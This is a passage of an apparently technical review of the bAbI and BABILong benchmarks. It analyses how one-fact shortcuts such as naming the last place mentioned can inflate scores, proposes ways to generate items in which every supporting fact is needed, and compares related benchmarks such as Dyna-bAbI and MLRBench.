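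The finding doesn't automatically carry over to BABILong, because the researchers didn't test bAbI stories. Whole documents can be reordered without changing the answer, but swapping two sentences in a bAbI story changes what happened. To test BABILong this way, researchers would have to keep the story in order and vary how much book text separates its sentences. For example, they could place the sentence where John picks up the milk near the beginning and his journey to the garden either in the middle or near the end, with everyone else's last journey before his. Only the position of the journey would affect a model that used the last-place rule, whereas a model that chained facts would also do worse when the pick-up was hard to find.

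The position of the facts affects BABILong scores. When Kuratov and colleagues put all the facts of QA1 stories in one quarter of the text, GPT-4-Turbo scored lowest when that quarter was in the middle. This result can't show whether a model uses two facts, because the facts were moved together and QA1 questions need only one.

The experiment might also be uninformative with current models. The weakest-link effect largely disappeared when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering. A model that finds every fact regardless of position would do equally well in every arrangement, whether it used one fact or two.

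### What fine-tuned models show

Kuratov and colleagues also showed that very small models can solve BABILong after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). They used the 130-million-parameter Mamba, as well as RMT and its later version, ARMT, both built on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained each model on one task at a time, with 10,000 examples and texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. These models did far better than general-purpose models up to 100 times their size. On QA1, ARMT still worked at 50 million tokens.

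These results show that the tasks are solvable and that the untrained models' low scores don't come from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. The 50-million-token record shows that a model can recognise story sentences and remember them through a very large amount of irrelevant text, but it isn't evidence of chaining, because QA1 needs only one fact.

Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that bAbI's small vocabulary makes story sentences easier for fine-tuned models to find, since the models can quickly learn which words mark them. They say the distractor facts, which use the same vocabulary, partly make up for this. A model that can pick out story sentences still has to decide which of them matter.

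That concession is about finding the story, but fine-tuning also makes shortcuts within the story a bigger concern. A model without fine-tuning is given two examples and an explanation of the rules, while a fine-tuned model is trained on 10,000 examples. That training reinforces any pattern that predicts the answer, including patterns too weak for a person to notice. Because the test stories come from the same simulator, those patterns will also help in the test. The model may never have to learn a method that works anywhere else, and RMT's collapse when Das and colleagues changed the place names shows how narrow the result can be.

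If the last-place rule fails on about 6,250 of the 10,000 QA2 training stories, as the idealised model predicts, then a fine-tuned model with a near-perfect score on QA2 must have learned something better. It could be tracking objects, or using a collection of narrower rules that together cover most of what the simulator produces.

Kuratov and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, on 1,000 QA1 examples and tested them on the other tasks without background text. GPT-3.5 improved on QA2 to QA5, while Mistral got worse. GPT-3.5 may have become better at finding people, which is one of the steps in QA2, or it may just have learned the answer format. We would expect Mistral to get worse if it had learned to answer from the last sentence about the person in the question. That rule always works on QA1 but can't be applied when the question names only an object. But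 training on a thousand nearly identical questions can also damage a model's other abilities, whatever rule it learns.

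## Ordering facts and choosing questions so that every fact is needed

One-fact rules succeed because of the order in which events happen to occur, and a generator can control that order. It must still follow the rules of the bAbI world, including those on picking up and dropping objects. *bAbI tasks*, the documentation for a public version of the generator, also includes a rule that nobody can go to the room they are already in. QA2 uses only three actions (going, getting and dropping), so an object can change hands only if one person drops it and another picks it up in the same room.

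According to the documentation, the supporting-fact labels come from a record the program keeps as it writes a story. After each sentence, it records what a reader would know and which sentences that knowledge came from. For example, if John is in the kitchen and grabs the milk, the program records that the milk is in the kitchen. The labelled sentences are enough to derive the answer, though a shorter derivation may exist.

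In a QA2 story, the journey that matters is the carrier's latest one if the object was last picked up, or the carrier's last one before the drop if it was last dropped. Five conditions follow from this and the other rules. They are derived here, not taken from a published design.

### Five conditions

More than one person should handle objects. Smerity, in *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*, prints a bAbI item that breaks this condition. John goes to the bedroom, Mary picks up the football, Sandra goes to the bedroom and the hallway, and Mary goes to the garden and the office. The question is where the football is, and the answer is the office. Nobody except Mary touches anything, so a reader doesn't have to match the football in the question to the football in the story. The office is also the last place named. This story meets the condition:

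> Mary picked up the football. John picked up the milk. Mary went to the garden. John went to the office.
> *Where is the football?* Garden.

If Mary and John had picked up each other's objects, the answer would be the office. A reader who skips the pick-ups has to guess between the two places.

The person carrying the object should move after picking it up. Otherwise, the answer is often in the sentence just before the pick-up, as it is here:

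> Sandra went to the kitchen. Sandra picked up the milk. Daniel went to the office. John went to the hallway.
> *Where is the milk?* Kitchen.

One more journey fixes this:

> Sandra went to the kitchen. Sandra picked up the milk. Daniel went to the office. Sandra went to the garden. John went to the hallway.
> *Where is the milk?* Garden.

The place mentioned before the pick-up is out of date, the first one mentioned after it is where Daniel went, and the last is where John went.

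Anyone who drops the object should then go somewhere else. If they stay put, a reader can ignore the drop:

> Mary picked up the apple. Mary went to the garden. John went to the office. Mary dropped the apple.
> *Where is the apple?* Garden.

Mary is in the garden whether or not she still has the apple. If she leaves, the drop matters:

> Mary picked up the apple. Mary went to the garden. John went to the office. Mary dropped the apple. Mary went to the kitchen.
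> *Where is the apple?* Garden.

A reader who misses the drop will now answer "kitchen". The drop makes the pick-up redundant, so only the drop and the journey to the garden are necessary.

*Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) describes the simulator that preceded bAbI's, and two of its stories meet this condition. In one, Joe leaves the milk in the office and goes to the bathroom. In the other, which uses names from *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring passes from Gollum to Bilbo to Frodo, who drops it at Mount Doom and returns to the Shire. But Frodo's arrival at Mount Doom is described just before the last mention of the ring, so choosing the place named just before that mention still gives the right answer. A story that meets one condition, or even several, can still be open to a shortcut.

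QA3 questions, which ask where an object was before some place X, need more protection. This story has none:

> Mary picked up the football. Mary went to the office. Mary went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen.
> *Where was the football before the garden?* Office.

Only Mary enters the garden, so a reader can trace her route without knowing that she has the football. Other people should therefore visit X too:

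> Mary picked up the football. Mary went to the office. Daniel went to the kitchen. Mary went to the garden. Daniel went to the garden.
> *Where was the football before the garden?* Office.

A reader who follows the last person to enter the garden will now wrongly answer "kitchen". If Mary then dropped the football and Daniel picked it up, tracing the current holder's route would give the same answer.

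There is still a weakness, because the question itself reveals that the football reached the garden. If we replace Mary's journey to the garden with a journey somewhere else, the question no longer has an answer, so it can't have a different one. A second visit solves this:

> Mary picked up the football. Mary went to the office. Mary went to the garden. Mary went to the kitchen. Daniel went to the hallway. Mary went to the garden.
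> *Where was the football before the garden?* Kitchen.

If Mary goes to the bedroom last instead, the football has been in the garden only once, and the answer changes to "office". Adding "Daniel went to the garden" at the end gives the garden a second visitor again. In that seven-sentence story, the answer changes if you change any of who picked up the football, where Mary was before her second visit, or where she goes last.

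Finally, people should end up in different places. In this story, they don't:

> Mary picked up the milk. John went to the garden. Mary went to the garden. Sandra went to the garden.
> *Where is the milk?* Garden.

It makes no difference who has the milk. If John goes to the kitchen and Sandra to the hallway, the pick-up becomes necessary.

The same problem occurs in questions about images. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated questions about pictures of simple shapes and recorded the steps needed to answer each one. One example asks for the colour of the cube behind the cylinder. The picture has two cubes, and a reader needs the cylinder to tell which one is meant, but both are brown, so the reader can answer without finding the cylinder.

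Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each question to find the shortest version that still gave the right answer. For questions about an object's attributes, the models' accuracy was unrelated to the original number of steps but fell as the shortened version got longer. If the same is true of bAbI stories, the number of necessary facts would predict difficulty better than the labels do.

### Choosing the question

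The choice of question can reveal the answer even when the story is well ordered. Weston, Chopra and Bordes generated questions by picking a random sentence from the last few steps of the story. If it mentioned an object, they asked where the object was. If it mentioned only a person, they asked where that person was, or had been before. The facts needed for the answer could be as many as 65 sentences back, but the question was always about a person or object mentioned recently. In the version with a limit of one step, that person or object was always in the last sentence.

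A safer method is to fix the story's length in advance, finish the simulation, and then choose the question's object at random from all those whose location a reader can work out. A reader then cannot tell from the ending which object the question will be about.

Weston, Chopra and Bordes also ran a nearly direct test of one-fact rules. One version of their network answered each question from a single retrieved sentence. Another retrieved two, using the first to find the second. On questions about people and objects mentioned within the last five steps, the one-sentence network scored 44.4% and the two-sentence network 99.9%. Without information about sentence order, the one-sentence network scored only 18.5%, no better than guessing among the five rooms.

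The 44.4% probably overstates how well the one-sentence network answers questions about objects, because some of the questions were about where a person is now, which need only one fact. When all the questions were about people, the network scored 60.8%. If half of the mixed questions were about people and were equally easy, it answered about 28% of the object questions correctly. This is a rough estimate, since the real proportion could be different.

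### Why the conditions should not always hold

Discarding every story that breaks a condition would create new shortcuts. Suppose four people end up in four different places, and the generator rejects every story in which the last place named is the answer. A model trained on the remaining stories can learn to rule that place out and guess among the other three, which raises its chance of being right from 25% to 33%. It would be better to let the last place be the answer in a quarter of the stories.

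Requiring three objects to have three different carriers can cause a similar problem. A reader who sees Sandra take the apple and Daniel take the football can rule both of them out as the carrier of the milk. If the story has four people, only two candidates remain. The generator should therefore sometimes let one person carry two objects. BABILong-soft, the version of BABILong in which Das and colleagues stopped the key person from travelling after a certain point, also has a rule that was meant to protect the answer but can reveal it.

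Making every answer equally common doesn't solve this. Johnson and colleagues rejected some of their generated questions to balance the answers within each family of similarly worded questions. A model that never saw the picture scored close to chance on questions about size, colour, material and shape, but 60% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists. They suggest that questions with longer descriptions, such as "large red cube", may more often have had the answer "no". On counting questions, where the generator could not fully balance the answers, the model scored 42%, although the answers ranged from zero to ten.

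The answers in bAbI therefore have to be balanced so that a rule can't predict them from cues such as which journey comes last, which comes straight after the pick-up, or who travels most. If the story hid who picked up the object, each person should be equally likely to have it.

### How low the one-fact ceiling can go

Suppose *k* people end a story in *k* different places, and one of them is carrying the object. Suppose also that each is equally likely to be the carrier, given everything in the story except who picked up the object. A rule that ignores who picked it up is then right with probability at most 1/*k*, because at most one of the *k* people is in the place it names.

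A one-fact rule could use the pick-up instead, but "Mary picked up the milk" doesn't mention a place. If all *p* places are equally likely, a guess is right with probability 1/*p*. The *k* people are in different places, so *p* is at least *k* and 1/*p* is at most 1/*k*. The last-place rule achieves 1/*k*, so 1/*k* is the highest score a one-fact rule can get. It equals the score from guessing only when *k* = *p*.

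With six places, the numbers are as follows. The second column uses the earlier idealised model, in which people's final places are independent.

| People | Last-place rule, independent places | One-fact ceiling, different places | Random stories with everyone in a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 20.0% | 9.3% |
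| 6 | 30.6% | 16.7% | 1.5% |

For bAbI's usual four people and six places, putting everyone in a different place reduces the last-place rule's score from 37.5% to 25%, while guessing scores 16.7%. A generator could produce random stories and keep the 28% that meet this condition. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) also rejects generated items, because most would otherwise need only one or two facts. With six people, 98% of stories would be rejected, so assigning the places directly would be more efficient.

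Having six people would also create another way to skip a fact. If they always occupy six different places, a reader who has found the other five knows where the carrier is without reading about the carrier's journey. With four people, the same method leaves three possible places, so a guess is right 33% of the time. If people's places are independent, ruling out the others' places doesn't help, but the last-place rule is right 37.5% of the time again. Keeping people in separate places therefore makes the pick-up harder to skip but the carrier's journey easier to skip.

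### Paired stories

Pairs of stories avoid this trade-off. Let S and S′ be two stories that differ only in fact *i*, with the same question *q* but different correct answers, *a* and *a*′. A rule that doesn't depend on fact *i*, either to choose sentences or to answer from them, gives the same answer for both stories, so it gets at most one right.

A deterministic rule receives the same usable information from both stories, so it gives the same output for both. The correct answers, *a* and *a*′, differ, so the rule can't get both stories right.

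If the rule is randomised, it answers *a* with some probability *x* and *a*′ with some probability *y*, and these are the same for both stories. Since the two answers are different, *x* + *y* ≤ 1. When the rule is run separately on each story, the probability that it gets both right is:

*xy* ≤ ((*x* + *y*)/2)² ≤ 1/4

It reaches 1/4 only if it picks each of the two correct answers half the time. A rule that guesses evenly among four places, including both correct answers, gets both stories right 1/16 of the time.

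The proof requires running the model on each story separately, because a model that sees both together could notice that one word has changed and give two different answers. The stories must also have the same number of sentences. Otherwise, a model that counts sentence positions could give different answers without using the changed fact.

A QA2 item needs one pair for each supporting fact, because a rule that ignores the pick-up might still use the journey. The two pairs can share a story, so each group has three versions: the original, one with a different pick-up and one with a different journey. A rule that ignores either fact will get all three right at most a quarter of the time.

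A competent model also loses points under this scoring. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three stories right only 86% of the time. A low group score therefore doesn't show that the model used a shortcut, but a high one is strong evidence that its answers depend on both facts. On 100 pairs, the score of a rule that averages 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the rule would be very unlikely to score 50%.

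Trivedi and colleagues use a related method for questions about ordinary text. They group each question with versions of the text that lack some supporting facts. A model gets no credit for the original unless it also recognises that the other versions don't contain enough information. On HotpotQA, they attributed 19 fewer points of answer F1 to disconnected reasoning when they trained and tested models on these groups.

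### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

Deletion works less well in bAbI because each event has to be possible given the earlier ones. Suppose Mary goes to the garden, then the office, then the garden again. Without the middle sentence, she goes to the garden when she is already there. If we delete the only sentence in which Joe picks up the milk, he later drops something he never had. A reader can assume that Joe had the milk from the start, but then we can't tell whether a model's answer reflects the missing fact or that assumption.

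Many deletions also leave the question without an answer. A model that normally chooses among six places would need to be told that "can't tell" is allowed. Deletion shortens the story too, and the shorter length could itself be a cue.

In other datasets, deleting a fact still leaves a valid example. *CLEVR_HYP* (2021) pairs each image with a sentence describing a change to it and asks about the result. Its generator keeps a question only if the answer would be different without the change. This test is reasonable because the unchanged image is still valid.

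Replacing a bAbI sentence keeps the story the same length and usually leaves the question with a definite answer, but the new sentence can also be illegal. If Mary goes to the kitchen next, the replacement can't send her there first. If Mary picks up an object, John can't replace her in that sentence unless he is in the same room as the object. The generator therefore has to check every later event as well as the new sentence.

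The room requirement affects the ceiling because the four people are equally likely to have picked up the milk only if all of them are in the room with it. If four people are placed at random in six rooms, all four land in the same room only once in 216 times. If the story shows that only Mary was in the room with the milk, a reader can work out that she took it without being told. The simplest solution is to start everyone in the same randomly chosen room, which the text doesn't name.

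### A procedure for generating items

These requirements suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Simulate a story of a length fixed in advance, with everyone and everything starting in one room.
2. Choose an object at random, compute its location, and list the supporting facts.
3. Replace each supporting fact in turn with the legal alternatives, check the rest of the story, and recompute the answer. Discard the story if any supporting fact has no replacement that changes the answer.
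4. Run the known one-fact rules and record which are right, but don't discard stories because a rule solves them.
5. Balance the dataset so that each person is equally often the carrier in otherwise identical stories, and keep the paired stories together for scoring.
6. Report the highest score that any one-fact rule achieves, next to the score from guessing.

The public generator already checks that actions are legal and records supporting facts, so the first three steps would need little new code. Its developers say it can't reproduce the original bAbI dataset exactly because it is a rewrite, but an exact copy isn't needed here.

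For an example of the procedure, let the hidden starting room be the hallway. The simulator produces this story:

> Sandra picked up the apple. Daniel picked up the football. Mary picked up the milk. John went to the garden. Mary went to the office. Daniel went to the bathroom. Sandra went to the kitchen.
> *Where is the milk?* Office.

The supporting facts are the third sentence, in which Mary picks up the milk, and the fifth, in which she goes to the office. The generator now replaces each one.

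| Replacement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | Office |
| John picks up the milk | Garden |
| Daniel picks up the milk | Bathroom |
| Sandra picks up the milk | Kitchen |
| Mary goes to the bedroom | Bedroom |
| Mary goes to the garden | Garden |
| Mary goes to the hallway | None, because she is already there |

Both facts pass the substitution test. Choosing the last place mentioned gives "kitchen", and choosing the nearest place after the milk gives "garden", so both rules fail. No place is mentioned before the milk, so choosing the nearest earlier place gives no answer. But choosing the second place in the story gives the right answer, and some rule will work for any single story.

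To balance the item, the generator keeps four versions, one for each person who could have picked up the milk, with the answers office, garden, bathroom and kitchen. Any deterministic rule that ignores who picked up the milk gives the same answer for all four versions, so it is right for at most one of them.

Each version then needs a partner in which the carrier goes somewhere else, and the bedroom is the only free place that is legal here. That makes eight stories, four of which have the bedroom as the answer. The free place therefore has to vary from one set of eight to the next, or a model could learn to favour the bedroom. Always answering with the second place in the story is right in only two of the eight, when Mary takes the milk to the office and when she takes it to the bedroom. Always answering with the last place is also right in two.

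The reported ceiling for this design would be 25%, against 16.7% for guessing. Nobody can list every possible rule in advance, so a careful designer would also train a model that can retrieve only one sentence, like the first network in *Memory Networks*, and report its score on new stories. If it scored well above 25%, the balancing would have missed a rule.

All eight stories end with someone carrying the milk. If a dataset contained only such stories, a reader could answer by finding the person who last touched the object and naming the last place that person went, without understanding what dropping means. To prevent this shortcut, half of the sets could end with a drop. Mary could go to the office, leave the milk there, and then go to the bedroom. The answer would still be the office, but a reader who ignored the drop would say "bedroom".

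The generator can replace the drop with an unrelated journey, which leaves Mary holding the milk and changes the answer to "bedroom". It can't use "John dropped the milk", because Mary has the milk.

### Using both facts without following a chain

A model that passes all these tests must be using every supporting fact, but it doesn't have to follow a chain from the question. It could keep a list of where everything is and update it after each sentence. When Mary picks up the milk, the model would record that the milk is with her. When she goes to the office, the model would change the location of both to "office". When the question arrives, the model only has to look up where the milk is.

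This method combines the facts in the order of the story, whereas the intended solution is to start from the milk, identify Mary and then look for her journey. Both methods give the right answers for all the paired stories, so accuracy doesn't show which one was used. Trivedi and colleagues similarly caution that their own test detects only one kind of failure to combine facts. They consider the precise definition of a meaningful combination partly subjective.

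Testing models on each step of a question as well as the whole shows that they can have all the necessary information and still fail to combine it. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 967 four-step questions. Even when models answered every step correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right if they had to answer immediately. Writing out their reasoning raised this by about 22 percentage points.

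Researchers could do the same with QA2 by asking "Who has the milk?" and "Where is Mary?" in separate runs on the same story. If a model answers both correctly but gets "Where is the milk?" wrong, it has trouble combining the facts. If it gets the milk's location right but gets who has it wrong, it is probably not finding the location by identifying Mary first.

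## Generators and benchmarks that try to enforce several steps

Several existing tests make some of these shortcuts fail. Dyna-bAbI, the generator by Tamari and colleagues, is the closest to the procedure above. The original simulator has a separate fixed script for each task, while Dyna-bAbI has a settings file where a researcher chooses the events, question types, story length and a filter for selecting items.

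### Filtering by the number of facts

Tamari and colleagues filter questions by the number of supporting facts. Their main test mixes seven bAbI tasks, including QA1, QA2, QA3 and QA5. Of its 3,000 questions, 61% have three supporting facts, 28% have two and 11% have one.

The test also combines things that appear only separately in training. In the training stories, pronouns occur only in sentences about journeys, such as "Following that, he went to the kitchen". In the test, "he" can also pick up an object. Giving is another example. People give each other things in some of the original stories, but the questions about those stories never ask where anyone is. The new test does ask, as in this invented item:

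> Jeff went to the office. Mary went to the garden. Jeff gave Daniel the apple.
> *Where is Daniel?* Office.

Jeff can't hand over an apple from another room, so Daniel must be with him. The one-fact rule that always works on QA1 is to take the last sentence about the person in the question. It fails here because that sentence names no place, and the last-place rule fails too.

Tamari and colleagues trained five models on the original tasks and tested them on both versions. EntNet and STM were designed for tasks like bAbI, BiDAF is a general question-answering model, and RoBERTa and T5 are language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

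| Model | Original seven tasks | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| EntNet | 96.8% | 22.2% |
| STM | 99.4% | 26.7% |
| BiDAF | 99.98% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 99.98% | 57.7% |
| T5 | 99.8% | 49.6% |

In a 2021 preprint, Tamari and colleagues gave T5's score on the mix as 62.7%. The published 49.6% is more plausible, because it agrees with their breakdown of T5's answers:

| Supporting facts | Questions | T5 accuracy |
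|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 86.8% |
| 2, no giving | 734 | 71.8% |
| 2, with giving | 99 | 5.1% |
| 3, no giving | 1,365 | 44.3% |
| 3, with giving | 468 | 15.2% |

Accuracy falls as the number of facts rises, as we would expect if the extra facts matter. But T5 scored 72% on one set of two-fact questions and 5% on another, so an unfamiliar combination can lower accuracy more than an extra fact does. T5 would have scored 58% overall without the questions that involve giving, so those questions explain only part of the drop. Other new combinations may explain more of it.

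T5 scored over 90% on the new questions after training on as few as 500 extra examples of each question type. This is only weak evidence that T5 chains reasoning steps, since the extra examples could also have taught it patterns specific to the new generator.

A better test kept some combinations out of training. T5, trained on 17,000 filtered examples, scored 95.8% on the mix, including 93.8% on questions with three or more facts. Many of the questions combined elements in ways T5 had not seen, so memorised patterns are a less likely explanation for its score. When T5 was instead trained on the original stories with extra questions added, it scored 71.6%, even though this method produced 190,158 training examples. Tamari and colleagues call the 71.6% a marginal improvement, which is reasonable compared with the preprint's 62.7% but not compared with 49.6%.

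The filter relies on the simulator's list of supporting facts, so it checks that a proof uses three facts but not that each one is necessary. It also leaves the order of events random. If only one person in a story handles anything, the story can have three labelled facts, but a reader can still ignore who is holding the object. Tamari and colleagues report no scores for one-fact rules on the mix, so we don't know the highest score such a rule could reach.

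They did find signs of shortcuts in a larger test that mixes twelve tasks. They took 446 questions such as "Is Daniel in the office?", all with the answer "yes", and also put them to T5 in the form "Where is Daniel?" T5 answered 79% correctly in the "where" form but only 48% in the yes-or-no form. A model that reliably tracked everyone's location should do about equally well on both.

### Does agreement with a real-text benchmark help?

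Tamari and colleagues also checked whether the new mix ranks models in the same order as SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Using about 20 models, they found a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.08 for QA2. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be none.)

QA2 could hardly have correlated with anything, because 16 of the 20 models scored exactly 100% on it. Its low correlation shows that the task was too easy for these models after training, but not whether they solved it with one fact or two.

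Part of the 0.92 correlation arises because every model pre-trained on ordinary text beat every model that was not, on both SQuAD and the mix. Among the ten pre-trained models alone, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.75, which is still fairly high, so the mix probably measures something useful about language models. But SQuAD questions are about single passages and often need only one sentence, so agreement with SQuAD is not evidence that a test requires several steps.

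### Distractors that look like the story

Dyna-bAbI changes the story and adds no background text. In *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) worked on the background text instead. Their benchmark, MLRBench, has seven kinds of bAbI question in seven languages. They had language models write passages of 100 to 200 words, each based on a story sentence. A passage might reuse the person's name, the object or the action in an unrelated context. They then padded each story with the passages most similar to it.

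Surrounding the story with look-alike passages should stop a model from finding it by style alone, but this made little difference. On texts of 2,000 to 12,000 tokens, average accuracy was 72% with the look-alike passages, 74% with ordinary text and 75% with random characters. If that holds for BABILong, the contrast between bAbI sentences and old novels inflates scores by only a few points, at least at these lengths.

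Look-alike passages can also make the answer key unreliable. One of the prompts asks for a passage containing the same person, action and object as the story sentence. If the generated passage describes a different Mary going to a different kitchen, a reader may not be able to tell which Mary the question is about.

Hengle and colleagues say MLRBench resists "short-circuiting", their term for answering from memorised knowledge or through other shortcuts, because its stories are synthetic and its tasks are difficult. The stories come from bAbI. The team changed the characters' names before translating the stories into each of the six languages other than English, so Mary became Meera in Hindi and María in Spanish. This may protect against memorisation, but the English version keeps the bAbI names.

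A low score is weak evidence against other shortcuts, because the model may have failed to find a simple method that works reliably. MLRBench keeps the story sentences in their original order, so rules based on sentence position work on it as they do on BABILong.

One of the two tasks that MLRBench classes as multi-hop needs only one fact. In the sample item, the bedroom is north of the bathroom and south of the kitchen, and the question is what the kitchen is north of. The second relation is enough, because if the bedroom is south of the kitchen, the kitchen is north of the bedroom. BABILong's table lists one relevant fact for QA4, the task with this kind of question.

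The scores also suggest that this task, which Hengle and colleagues call "association", belongs with the single-fact tasks. These are English results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with the text at two lengths:

| Task | Step-by-step prompt, 16K | Step-by-step prompt, 128K | Retrieval, 16K | Retrieval, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions (one fact) | 76% | 42% | 79% | 70% |
| Association | 66% | 26% | 62% | 66% |
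| Fact chaining | 30% | 8% | 19% | 16% |

The retrieval system gives the model the 100 sentences most similar to the question. With retrieval, accuracy at 128K held up on association, as on the basic questions, but stayed very low on fact chaining. Averaging the two "multi-hop" tasks would hide that difference.

The fact-chaining scores are too low to show much about how the model reasons. If the answers are the usual six places, guessing would score 17%, about what retrieval scored at either length. Across all tasks and languages, the step-by-step prompt scored 60% with no added text and 25% at 128K. Hengle and colleagues tested two other small models and found a similar decline, but they left out the leading commercial models because of the cost.

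Chen and colleagues made the Student Records dataset because the facts in BABILong are easy to tell apart from the background text. Each text in Student Records is a long list of records that have a student's ID, name, school, major and grade. The relevant records look exactly like the others, so a model can't pick them out by style.

Some Student Records questions give the model two student IDs and ask it to compare the students, which requires two facts but no hop. Others ask for the average grade. Every record then passes the substitution test, because changing any one grade changes the average, but no record determines which one to read next.

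### Answers that no single sentence contains

In QA2, one sentence always contains the answer word, which gives a one-fact rule something to find. Variable tracking, the task from the RULER benchmark on which RMT may have learned a shortcut, asks for a whole chain instead. Here is a small invented version:

> A = 52. B = 17. C = A. D = B. E = C. F = D.
> *Which variables equal 52?* A, C and E.

Deleting "C = A" or replacing it with "C = B" removes both C and E from the answer. Deleting or replacing "E = C" also changes the answer. Asking for every name in the chain makes it hard to skip a link, because skipping one usually leaves out a name. If each variable is assigned a value only once, there are no later changes to check, so naming the most recent item doesn't help.

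How well this works depends on the number of chains and the scoring. If the text contains only one chain, a program can list every variable without following any links. With two chains, as above, that answer is wrong, but a program could still guess. The lines for A and B contain numbers, so it can include A and exclude B directly. It then has to pick the correct two of the other four variables, and a random guess is right one time in six. With ten chains of three variables, 20 variables are left, which form 190 possible pairs, so a guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

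These figures assume that the answer must match exactly. If the score counts the correct variables in the answer without penalizing extra ones, a model can get full marks by listing every variable, however many chains there are. MLRBench has a milder form of this weakness because it accepts an output that includes the correct answer, so a model that names two places gets credit if either is right.

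Variable tracking also leaves out much of what makes bAbI interesting, such as people dropping objects or carrying them from place to place. A model can solve the task by matching variable names from line to line. This involves hops, but success doesn't show that the model can keep track of a changing situation.

An entity-tracking design by Kim and Schuster (2023) is aimed at changing situations. Its principle is that no single phrase should give away the final state. An invented example with boxes shows how this can work:

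> Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the map. Box 3 is empty. The key moves from Box 1 to Box 2. Everything in Box 2 moves to Box 3.
> *What is in Box 3?* The key and the map.

The last sentence identifies the right box but none of its contents, which the first two sentences place in other boxes. A reader who skips the key's move will leave the key out of the answer, and a reader who skips the final move will think Box 3 is empty. In a bAbI story, by contrast, the sentence about the carrier's last journey contains the complete answer.

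Even under this principle, some questions can be answered without tracking any changes. If the story had a fourth box that nobody touched, its opening description would still be the answer. A test built this way therefore needs separate scores for changed and unchanged boxes. It also needs a count of the changes to each box, because a long story may contain only one move that matters to the question.

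### Repairs to BABILong

Other researchers have kept BABILong's stories and changed how they select or present them. Mehta and colleagues selected QA3 items in which the object enters the place in the question more than once. They mention no other condition. If the football came from the bedroom both times, a model could still answer correctly from the first entry. A stricter filter would also require the object to come from a different place each time.

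At 0K, before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20% on these items, which is what guessing among the five other places would give. Olmo3-7B scored 31%. Mehta and colleagues then trained these models and a larger one, Qwen3-14B, on 4,000 examples of up to 8,000 tokens. Accuracy at 0K rose to between 79% and 99%, depending on the model and the training method. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

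The higher scores are well above 37.5%, the idealised model's estimate for the shortcut of following the last person to enter the place in the question. That estimate was for ordinary QA3 stories, and the shortcut could do better or worse on this selection. But the gap is large enough that the models with these scores were probably tracking the object, at least in stories from the same simulator. The selection is therefore useful even though it leaves some position rules intact.

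Chen and colleagues' numbering of the story sentences preserves their order, but it makes no fact more necessary and it helps the last-place rule.

Chen and colleagues' tests of other models do contain a hint that QA2 needs two facts. If a model has to find two facts independently, its QA2 accuracy should be about the square of its QA1 accuracy. GPT-4.1 fits this quite well:

| Length | QA1 | QA1 squared | QA2 |
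|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 87.8% | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| 64K | 78.7% | 61.9% | 66.4% |
| 128K | 69.4% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

If one easily found fact were enough to answer QA2, we would expect QA2 scores to be closer to QA1 scores. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56.4% on QA2 at 32K, where the same calculation predicts 76.9%. Something else must also have lowered its score, and the close match for GPT-4.1 may be partly luck.

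### Why "at least one" is weaker than "every one"

Of these researchers, only Krause, who ran a large model on a phone, checked the effect of removing facts from BABILong stories. But a question passed the check if at least one of its supporting facts was necessary. The story in which John picks up the milk, goes to the garden and drops it would pass, because the answer depends on his going to the garden. A check that required every supporting fact to be necessary would reject the story, because the answer stays the same if either the pick-up or the drop is removed.

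Adding supporting facts makes an item more likely to pass the weak check, which requires at least one fact to be necessary, and less likely to pass the strong check, which requires all of them to be necessary. Suppose each fact has a 50% chance of being necessary, independently of the others. With three facts, an item has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing the weak check and a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of passing the strong one. The two checks are the same for QA1 and QA5, which have one supporting fact each.

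Even the strong check can't exclude position rules, so a benchmark needs balanced or paired stories as well.

Krause's results are still informative because the texts were so long. Each was about 990,000 tokens, and the supporting facts came at least 500,000 tokens before the question. The model answered 51 of 64 questions correctly with its normal attention mechanism, and 54 and 47 with two versions that keep only part of the text's stored data in fast memory.

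Krause doesn't separate the scores by task, but we can work out a minimum. If 32 of the questions came from single-fact tasks, the model must have answered at least 19 of the 32 QA2 and QA3 questions correctly (59%), even if it got every single-fact question right. In the idealised model, the last-place rule scores 37.5% on QA2 and the place-before rule scores about 22% on QA3, an average of 30%. The tested model probably did better than these one-fact rules, although 32 questions is a small sample.

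Krause also compared the compressed model's predictions with the uncompressed model's on eight long BABILong texts. The predictions differed about nine times as much when the compressed model had only about the last 16,000 tokens as when it had the whole text. So the distant text clearly affected the predictions, but the comparison can't show whether one distant fact was enough.

### Designs and the shortcuts they block

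In this table, "position rules" are rules such as answering with the last place mentioned, and "skipping a fact" means getting the right answer without one of the supporting facts. "Partly" means the design blocks the shortcut only for some questions or only in some forms.

| Design | Finding the facts by their style | Position rules | Skipping a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-bAbI | No background text | Partly | Partly |
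| MLRBench | Partly | No | No |
| Student Records, average grade | Yes | Yes | Yes, but there is no chain |
| Variable tracking, one chain | No | Yes | No |
| Variable tracking, many chains and exact scoring | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entity tracking with boxes | No background text | Partly | Partly |
| Harder QA3 items from Mehta and colleagues | No | Partly | No |
| Numbered sentences from Chen and colleagues | No | No | No |
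| Interleaved stories from Krause | No | Partly | Partly |

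## What a BABILong score supports

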